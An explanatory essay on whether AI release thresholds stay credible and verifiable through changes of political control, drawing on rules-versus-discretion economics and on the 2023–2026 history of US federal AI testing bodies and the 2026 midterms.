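# Whether AI release thresholds can be believed and checked when political control changes

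## What a release threshold is and what makes one believable

A release threshold is an announced limit beyond which a developer may not release an AI model, or may release it only under stated conditions. Governments set these limits by law or by agreement with developers, and some AI companies set their own. At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Thresholds are attractive because people argue about danger before the model exists, when nobody has a finished product to lose.

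*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold by what they measure. A compute threshold is set on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can forecast that number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger, so it works best as a filter. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to pick out models whose makers owe extra duties. A capability threshold is set on what the model can do, which developers and overseers find out by testing it on dangerous tasks, known as a capability evaluation. A risk threshold states how much expected harm is too much. Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades, and US guidance holds that failures which would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Aircraft engineers can calculate such risks from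 failure records, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide mainly by capabilities and to use risk estimates to help set the capability thresholds.

### The six parts of a threshold

A complete threshold specifies the quantity measured, the cut-off, the test, the judge, the consequence and the procedure for amending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls promises of this kind "if-then commitments". The table gives a precise and a vague version of an invented rule for a government worried about models that can break into computer systems.

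| Part | Precise version | Vague version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Number of 100 simulated break-ins that the model completes without human help | "Dangerous cyber capability" |
| Cut-off | 40 | A "substantial" number |
| Test | Ten attempts per task, on the final model, with its trained refusals removed | "Suitable evaluations" |
| Judge | A named public laboratory that runs the test itself | "The responsible team" |
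| Consequence | No release until the laboratory, testing with safeguards on, counts fewer than 5 | The developer "will consider" a delay |
| Amendment | Published draft and reasons; in force after 12 months; no effect on models already under test | "Updated as needed" |

A model that completes 55 of the tasks cannot be released under the precise rule, but it could be if any one of the rule's six parts were loosened.

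If the quantity is vague, the developer can argue that the test never measured *dangerous* capability because simulated networks have no human defenders. If the cut-off is vague, the developer can argue that 55 is not "substantial" because a rival's model already completes 50. If the test is vague, the developer can give the model one attempt instead of ten and leave its refusals on, which might lower the score to 20. If the judge isn't clearly specified, the decision may fall to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch. If the consequence is vague, the company can briefly consider a delay and then release the model. If the amendment procedure is loose, someone can raise the cut-off to 60 in the week the score arrives.

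Companies publish their capability thresholds and planned responses in safety frameworks, which provide real examples of how thresholds are worded. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Google DeepMind had replaced a numerical cut-off (AI research accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate) with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and three named review councils with an "appropriate governance function". An outsider could have caught the company breaking the older wording but would struggle to do so with the newer. Neither change proves bad faith, since the older wording may have been wrong.

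Legislation can have loopholes too. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill gives the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a model for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, which is a firmer consequence than anything in the voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June. However, the developer could also release the model if the government didn't finish its review in time, so an understaffed agency would let models through whenever it missed the deadline. MeriTalk mentions no score at which a model fails, and the agency seems to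 decide the cut-off by its own judgement.

### Credible and verifiable

Precision helps outsiders check a threshold, but it does not make anyone believe the threshold will be applied. A threshold is credible when those it affects expect the overseer to apply it even when doing so has serious downsides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines a credible commitment as one that others believe will be kept. A threshold is verifiable when someone other than the developer and the overseer can establish whether a model crossed it and whether the promised consequence followed.

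A threshold can be credible without being verifiable, or verifiable without being credible. An intelligence agency might publish its cut-off but keep its test tasks and all scores secret. If it has twice stopped a flagship launch at great expense to the company, developers will believe it would do so again. But when a third model comes out, no outsider can tell whether it passed or the agency let it through despite failing. In the second case, a government might meter data centres and keep a public register, so that anyone can see when a model crosses its compute threshold. If it has openly waived the threshold for each of the last three models because a foreign rival was catching up, developers have little reason to expect it to enforce the threshold on the next one.

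Outsiders cannot check whether conduct complies with the voluntary US testing scheme because they have not seen its framework. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Even the regulator may struggle to check whether a developer has complied. Developers know their model's training data, training methods and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), while the regulator usually has to prove non-compliance from outside. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) says this imbalance leaves considerable room for evasion. It discusses two responses, demanding full access and shifting the burden of proof to the developer, but neither gives the public a way to check the regulator.

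### Fixed, time-varying and stochastic rules, and discretion

A fixed rule, such as a cut-off of 40 tasks, stays the same until someone formally amends it. A time-varying rule changes by a schedule, formula or review procedure that the overseer announced in advance, such as a cut-off that falls by five tasks every January. Under a stochastic rule, chance decides the cut-off, the test content, the timing or which model the overseer checks. The laboratory might draw its 100 tasks at random from a pool of 5,000 to discourage gaming, which means passing a test without having the property it is meant to show. Discretion means deciding each case on its merits without a binding rule.

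A time-varying rule differs from discretion because it is announced in advance. An overseer who uses a published formula to adjust the cut-off in response to events is still following a rule, but an official who moves it after seeing the score is using discretion, even if they call it a rule.

### Time inconsistency

Even a competent, honest overseer who is devoted to the public can have a credibility problem because of time inconsistency. A plan can be best when the overseer announces it, but the overseer may still want to abandon it when the time comes to act.

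Suppose a developer has to decide whether to build safeguards into a new model, and they can only be added during development. The finished model will bring benefits of 50, including 30 in profit for the developer. Without safeguards, it will also cause expected harm of 40 to other people. Safeguards cost the developer 15 and reduce the expected harm to 5. The overseer announces that it will block any model without safeguards.

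| Outcome | Benefits | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Overseer blocks the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 50 | 15 | 5 | 30 |

The developer finishes the model without building the safeguards. The overseer can now block it, for a net result of 0, or allow its release, for a net result of 10, so it allows the release. The developer expected this, which is why it skipped the safeguards and saved 15. If it had believed that the overseer would block a model without safeguards, it would have built them, because a profit of 15 (30 less 15) is better than nothing. The net result would then have been 20 higher, at 30, and the overseer would never have had to block anything.

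The idea comes from the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), whose *Rules Rather than Discretion* showed that choosing the best action at each moment can produce a worse result than sticking to a rule, even when everyone agrees on the goal and policymakers understand the effects of their actions. One of their examples is close to the case above. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, they are worth protecting with dams and levees. People know this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees. If the government had firmly ruled out protection in advance, nobody would have moved in and no dams or levees would have been needed.

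The result holds even when officials are not selfish. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of their Nobel prize, stresses that the result does not come from a conflict of goals between government and citizens. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it holds even in a society of identical households.

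The economists' models have many small households, none of which can move policy alone. But only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and one of them might skip safeguards to force the overseer's hand. The example also assumes that everybody knows the harm is 40. In practice the overseer will be unsure, and an honest change of mind about the danger will look much like a loss of nerve.

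Economists have proposed several ways to make the threat believable, and the Academy's account covers the main ones. One is reputation. Suppose developers trust an overseer that has always blocked, and never again trust one that has given way. By blocking, the overseer loses 10 today but protects a gain of 20 on each later model. Blocking is worthwhile if the overseer expects to handle at least half a further model on average, which requires at least a one-in-three chance, after each model, of still being in charge for the next.

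Another way to make rules believable is to make them slow to change. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate economic rules that took effect only after two years, and they preferred simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious. The Academy points out that a simple rule cannot respond to events nobody foresaw, and may do worse than discretion. This objection is stronger for AI, because developers replace their leading models within months.

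The government can also hand the decision to someone with different priorities. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 for appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does. In the example, an official who weighs harm a third more heavily than the public would count it as 53 against benefits of 50, and would actually block the model, not just threaten to. The same official would still release the version with safeguards.

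Developers may want a binding rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies that contribute to one AI product and would both gain if each could rely on the other to invest in it. Neither can bind itself to invest, so both would pay up to the amount they gained for regulation that held them to it. In the example above, the public gains from the commitment and the developer pays for the safeguards, so the developer would have less reason to ask for the rule.

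### Why turnover is a separate problem

All of this concerns an overseer whose goals stay the same. Political turnover, meaning a change in who controls the government, the legislature or the leadership of an oversight body, may bring in an overseer who never wanted the rule.

A successor might believe that the expected harm is 10 rather than 40. A release without safeguards would then net 40, and it would make no sense to spend 15 on safeguards that can prevent at most 10 of harm. The earlier overseer wanted to keep the threat but was tempted to drop it, whereas the successor thinks it was a mistake from the start. Appealing to the value of keeping one's word will not help, because the successor did not make the threat. A successor could also be stricter and lower the cut-off from 40 tasks to 20, in which case a developer that had built its safeguards around the old cut-off would have wasted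 part of its money.

The damage can also begin before the handover. Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration immediately affects people's expectations, and so their current decisions. In the example, the developer would lose a profit of 30 if the overseer blocked its model, and can avoid this by spending 15 on safeguards. Building them is therefore worthwhile only if the developer thinks the chance of enforcement is above one half. If an election is due before the model is ready and the likely winner dislikes the rule, the developer may stop building safeguards while the rule is still in force.

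In the United States, the November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, while President Trump kept his veto. Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts the Democrats' House seats at 250 or more. A successor can also weaken an overseer without repealing anything, by changing its staffing and reporting lines. According to AmericaTeVe's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, CAISSI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, lost one director within days and the next within months in 2026, and its staff were then asked to report informally to the White House.

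People who take both problems seriously still disagree about who should set the threshold and how, and five views recur. The first group wants fixed, published thresholds, so plain that everyone will notice when an overseer backs away from them. The second favours time-varying thresholds, because a threshold set for this year's models will be wrong for next year's, and would write the method of revision into the rule from the start. The third wants random checks and undisclosed tests, mainly out of worry that developers will prepare for tests they know about. This group can point to a footnote in which Kydland and Prescott allow that a randomised policy is sometimes the best one against people who react to it. The fourth doubts that anyone can write a sensible threshold for a model that does not exist yet, and would rather have an able overseer judge each model individually. The fifth thinks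 the choice of overseer matters more than the choice of rule, and would give the job to a body that politicians cannot easily command, or to several bodies at once.

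## How US oversight of AI models changed hands, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the United States has set up a federal body to test AI models, renamed it twice and put three people in charge of it in a single year. It has also introduced and then cancelled a rule that made developers report on their largest models. Presidents and their officials made all these changes without a vote in Congress, some by published order and others by private instruction. These years therefore show what happens to an overseer when political control changes and no statute protects it.

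### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It set a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, and required companies that trained or planned to train models above it to keep the government informed. They had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share the results of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that capacity would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days.

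A company that filed its report could release the model whatever the red team had found, so the reporting requirement was not a release threshold. The numbers applied only until the Commerce Department defined better ones. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to require quarterly reports, but it had not finalised it when Biden left office.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. He therefore did not need a new law, and the duty could be introduced and removed quickly. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. This ended the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump directed officials to review everything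 done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance".

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, so developers knew for the order's last six months that its reporting rule would probably be revoked if Trump won. Because any reports were confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether companies took the rule less seriously during that time. Filing a report takes little effort, so companies that had complied lost little when the order was revoked. The delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested would have needed an act of Congress, because an executive order cannot stop the next president from revoking it immediately.

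### Three names for one testing body

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The order never mentioned the institute, so the institute continued after the order ended. In May 2024 it published a strategic vision, committing to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices and support coordination between the organisations working on them. That August it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models before release. It then worked with its British counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025.

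Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the EA Crux Project, an online wiki, dates to June 2025. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", he said in his announcement. Under its new mission, as reproduced in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". By March 2026, the centre's chief of staff was presenting a slide (NIST, 2026) that listed five areas of focus, none of which included the word "safety": spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

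The centre still tested models for dangerous capabilities after Lutnick changed the stated purpose of its work. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, had joined under Biden and was in charge of AI safety there in July 2026. But as a contact point for industry, the centre has less reason to warn the public about an American model than an institute devoted to safety might have had.

In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, websites and non-statutory documents. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* identifies this as Executive Order 14434. The order did not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. It led to CAISI's third name, and by mid-October the center had become the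 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

This renaming seems to have changed very little. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the same sentence CAISI used, except that "SI" replaces "AI". According to the rest of the page, CAISSI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments. The mission does not allow it to set a release threshold or stop a launch.

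### A director removed, a page deleted, reports halted

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that this was partly because of the White House's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick to ask why both men had gone. He described Fall's departure as a resignation in one part of the letter and, citing press reports, as an ousting in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

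On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would hand over new models for testing before releasing them. Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the department's website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Neither the department nor the White House explained why at the time. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that White House officials had told the centre to take the page down while they finished a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter.

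There is no sign that the agreements themselves were cancelled. A month after the announcement disappeared, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) still described them as current and noted that they built on earlier partnerships that the centre had renegotiated to follow Lutnick's directives. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the relationships they had formed with the centre under Biden. But the department's own site no longer showed which companies had promised to submit their models.

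Executive Order 14409, the order officials had been finishing, was signed on 2 June. It assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. Those three would also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The following week, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. Some of their colleagues were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

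The centre still published some work after this, though several accounts treat it as the end of the centre's publications, and the Associated Press reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. In July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the Chinese model had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The same month, the centre and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Under its newest name, the centre has also issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, which appeared in a NIST news list in mid-November.

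The centre seems to have stopped publishing only some kinds of assessment. NIST's list contained no assessment of an American model. Khanna also complained that the centre's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it in the 2025 AI Action Plan to study these and publish "as appropriate". For release thresholds, the lack of published assessments of American models matters most, because those are the models whose release the US government is best placed to delay. The GLM-5.2 report compared a Chinese model with American ones already on sale, but readers could not learn from it whether the next American model had passed its tests.

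The objections have come from both parties and from industry. Budd, a Republican, asked in June for the centre to be allowed to publish as much as possible, saying open findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He also supported giving the National Security Agency a role. OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Turnover explains only part of these events, because the same president was in office throughout 2026 and some of the pressure on the centre came from a dispute between his officials over who should evaluate models.

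### Money and staff

The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, while Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million. The figures are compatible because Congress appropriates $10 million, and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for improving government technology, adds $5 million a year for two years.

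| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Budget according to the Associated Press | $10 million | About eight times as much, or roughly $80 million |
| Budget according to Transformer | About $15 million | Almost six times as much, or a little under $90 million |
| Staff according to Transformer | No headcount given | More than three times as many |

The dollar amounts for the UK are calculated from the ratios. They are similar, which suggests that the two outlets disagree about what counts as American funding but barely about the British total.

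OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list vulnerabilities found by the UK institute, but none found by the American centre. But Transformer describes the American staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, so the centre appears to lack people and money more than skill. With $15 million and no permanent director, it would struggle to run the kind of test described earlier, with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, on every leading model in the few weeks before its release.

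### Orders, instructions and requests

Each change came about in a different way, and the testing work itself came through better than the public's view of it.

| Change | How it was made | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reporting duty, January 2025 | Executive order | The institute and its voluntary agreements |
| AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, 2025 | Decision by the Commerce Secretary | Model testing, some senior staff, and the agreements in renegotiated form |
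| Burns leaves, April 2026 | White House demand for his resignation | The testing programme |
| Agreements disappear from the website, May 2026 | White House instruction | Apparently the agreements themselves |
| Model assessments halted, June 2026 | Instruction from administration officials | Internal testing, and some reports on Chinese models |
| CAISI becomes CAISSI, autumn 2026 | Followed an executive order on terminology | The opening statement of its mission |
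| Staff asked to report to a White House office, autumn 2026 | Informal request | CAISSI's formal place in the Commerce Department |

No row in the table involves an act of Congress, because the centre's responsibilities have no basis in statute. The Associated Press calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but it has little insulation in the sense used here. Lutnick could change its name and purpose by himself, and the White House could remove its director in his first week.

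The reporting duty ended by a public executive order on 20 January 2025, and anyone could read what replaced it. The changes in 2026 are much harder to follow because the officials who gave the instructions have not published them. Reuters noticed a dead link, unnamed people told the Journal about the halt to publication, and two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press about the new reporting line. Some details of these accounts may be wrong. An outsider trying to judge whether the government still applied a threshold would have had to rely on leaks.

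Informal changes are also harder to reverse cleanly than orders, which a new president can revoke in a sentence. A successor would have to find out about an unwritten understanding, such as who reads a test report first, before undoing it.

The testing continued through all of this, which is some reassurance to anyone who fears that a change of government would destroy the state's technical knowledge. But the testing had little effect on decisions. The centre was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6 in 2026, even though it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline. Transformer said this was because nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre.

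### Would the White House be a better home?

In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a Reuters summary of a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to manage the centre jointly with him, which would put the invitation in about April, the month Burns was removed. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions.

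Critics worry that the White House could alter the centre's findings, or withhold them to please the technology industry. Others argue, with some reason, that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre was a small unit inside NIST, and people with access to the president, rather than its staff, made the big decisions of 2026. Its test results might have counted for more if its staff had been present for those decisions.

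The British example offers some support. Like its US counterpart, the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, yet it feeds its findings into regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency. But the institute also has several times the money of its US counterpart, and developers publish some of what it finds, so it is hard to know how much of its influence comes from being close to the government.

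Closeness to the White House could make a threshold more credible as long as the president wants to enforce it, because a failed test would reach the people able to block a release. It would not make the threshold easier to verify unless the White House also published the results, and its record on publishing is poor. Around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents on the voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project that followed a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The arrangement would also be more vulnerable to the next change of president, because Kratsios and Cairncross are political appointees whom a new president would normally replace, while NIST's career scientists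 would expect to stay.

The budget was still $10 million in November, though a few weeks is too short a time to judge.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some accounts give lower numbers because they were written before counting finished.

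This turnover differs from that of January 2025 because the new majorities in Congress cannot give CAISI orders. When they take over the committees in January 2027, they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but to change the law they need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the majorities would need about thirty House Republicans and eleven Republican senators.

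Democrats have promised many investigations. Lau and colleagues list AI companies, chip exports, data centres, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House among the subjects. Chip exports have received the most attention. Democrats have also signalled that they will examine whether AI companies disclose their safety incidents.

CAISSI is a less certain target. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how CAISSI's mission has changed since it was first renamed, what evaluations it now does, and how changes in leadership and staffing have affected its capacity and independence. This is a prediction for clients, but some Democrats had already asked related questions from the minority. Khanna demanded the reasons for the departures, the deleted documents and the halt to publication. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration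 about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting models and asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In January their party will gain the power to subpoena an answer, though the administration could fight a subpoena in court.

Democrats have not agreed on what to do after that. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Legislative proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of leading models and mandatory incident reports, but the Associated Press, in a December story carried by WPXI, found no clear consensus on which could pass. Some Republicans are interested too, and one co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation.

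The administration is going ahead with the voluntary accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September. The companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported after a meeting at the start of December that they also want an independent committee to first meet by 31 January 2027. That committee, not CAISSI, is to judge whether the companies have kept to the accord.

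## The case for fixed, published thresholds

Most of the 2026 changes to American oversight reached the public through leaks. People who favour fixed, published thresholds want a rule that officials could not dismantle in secret. Suppose an act of Congress forbade developers to release any model that completes 40 of 100 simulated break-ins until safeguards bring the count below 5. A president who wanted to change the threshold would have to publicly persuade Congress to do so. If he stopped enforcing it, anyone who could see a model's score would notice.

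Fixed, published thresholds would help developers too. In the earlier example, building safeguards was worthwhile only if the chance of enforcement was above one half. A rule that the next president can quickly revoke may not meet that condition in an election year, but a statute probably would. Developers would also know the threshold before training began, while they still had time to hire security staff and build the safeguards.

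Publication alone isn't enough, because Biden's reporting threshold was public and precise, and Trump still ended it on the first day of his second term. Fixed thresholds need to be published so that a retreat is visible, and they also need a legal form that makes them hard to reverse.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains the idea in detail. Karnofsky had worked on it in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Under an if-then commitment, a developer or regulator names in advance a dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, and the safeguards that a model with that capability must have. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer waits until they are.

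His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and would have to store its weights where terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

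People can agree to such a rule while disagreeing about when the danger will arrive. Someone who expects it next year thinks the rule will soon force developers to add safeguards, while someone who expects it in thirty years thinks the rule will require little more than some testing. There is also some evidence that such commitments help companies plan. Anthropic said that its security and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for models that crossed its next threshold, though this is the company's own account.

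Nobody can test the tripwire directly, because the ideal experiment would have volunteers build weapons. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as biology questions, and treat a low score as evidence that the model is far from the tripwire. They can set the published cut-off somewhat below the level of real danger to allow for errors in these tests.

Karnofsky called the work on the first thresholds "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that the tests and safeguards of 2024 might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also suggested that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which would let a company stop complying if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model. Announcing the exception in advance is better than inventing it later, but the company still decides whether it applies. He thought that voluntary commitments would not stop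 companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation would eventually have to back the thresholds. His essay is therefore a strong argument for announcing thresholds early but a much weaker one for keeping them fixed.

### A public limit with a classified test

The White House kept its 2026 testing framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay classified but argues that the threshold does not need to be. For decades, the US government has published the technical limits in its export controls, such as encryption key length or hardware performance, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes that it do the same for AI by keeping its attack tests secret and publishing the level of compute or capability at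 which a review begins.

De Mooy wrote after a summer in which an export-control order had shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Anthropic's customers learned that the government could shut off an important supplier without published criteria. Under her proposal, a developer could predict before training ended whether its model would face a review. Each review would end in one of five outcomes, from permission to proceed to a restriction under a named legal power, with written reasons.

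De Mooy would also cap the length of a review and allow the model's release by default when the time expired. This would create the same loophole as Gottheimer's bill if the agency were understaffed. She accepts the default because she thinks a government that wants to hold a model back for longer should have to cite the law that allows it.

The comparison with export controls is limited because nobody can look up how well a model breaks into networks the way a customer can look up the length of an encryption key. If the test is classified, the public knows the threshold but not whether a given model exceeds it. De Mooy's scheme would tell companies what to expect, but outsiders could not verify much unless the government also published the results. Her threshold also determines only which models the government reviews, and she wants officials to update it as the technology changes, so she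 at most partly agrees with people who want a fixed rule.

### Why a simple limit can beat a clever rule

An overseer with classified test results knows things that the public doesn't, which is a reason to give it some freedom. The case for limiting that freedom is that the overseer may be tempted to let a dangerous model through. Economists have studied the same tension in central banks. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) found that society could do best by legislating a cap on inflation and letting the bank choose any rate below it, without a more elaborate contract that takes the bank's whole record into account.

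In their model, people agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. The central bank then receives private information about the economy and sets inflation. Surprise inflation lowers unemployment, so the bank is always tempted to claim that conditions justify a little more. People know this and build it into their wages, so on average inflation is higher and unemployment is no lower.

The paper's main example is simple enough to work out by hand. Unemployment equals a constant *U*, plus expected inflation, minus actual inflation. Only the bank observes θ, the inflation rate that would suit current conditions if unemployment didn't matter. Society's loss is the square of unemployment plus the square of the gap between inflation and θ. Suppose *U* is 0.375 and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1.

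| Policy | Inflation the bank sets | Average inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discretion | Always 0 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Full discretion | 0.375 + θ/2 | 0.375 | 0.448 |
| Cap of 0.25 | 0.25 + θ/2, but never above 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Unreachable ideal | θ/2 | 0 | 0.307 |

The bank could reach the ideal only if everyone could see θ and the bank could bind itself in advance. Unemployment averages 0.375 in every row, because nobody is fooled on average. The cap prevents the highest inflation rates. It also helps when the bank stays below it, because people expect less inflation and the bank therefore needs less of it to keep unemployment down.

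As the temptation grows, the best cap gets tighter. In this example, the bank should have no freedom once *U* reaches 1. It should also have none if it knows nothing that the public doesn't because, as Athey and colleagues point out, society could then work out the best policy just as well as the bank.

A similar result holds for a person who wants to save but expects to be tempted to spend. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, found that the best set of restrictions always includes a minimum level of savings. Under some conditions the person needs no other restriction, and they suggest that the analysis may help explain regulations such as minimum schooling laws. However, Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the paper's results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", a penalty that destroys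 value without benefiting anyone, so a minimum alone isn't always enough.

For AI, these results favour a ceiling on the danger an overseer may accept. The overseer would have to block a model that completed 40 break-ins, but it could also block one that completed 35 if its classified tests revealed something alarming. The closest equivalent to money-burning would be a waiver the overseer could grant only after a slow and embarrassing public procedure. In the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, Kehoe proposes something milder for the Federal Reserve, which would have to explain itself to Congress in detail whenever it missed an announced target by more than a set amount.

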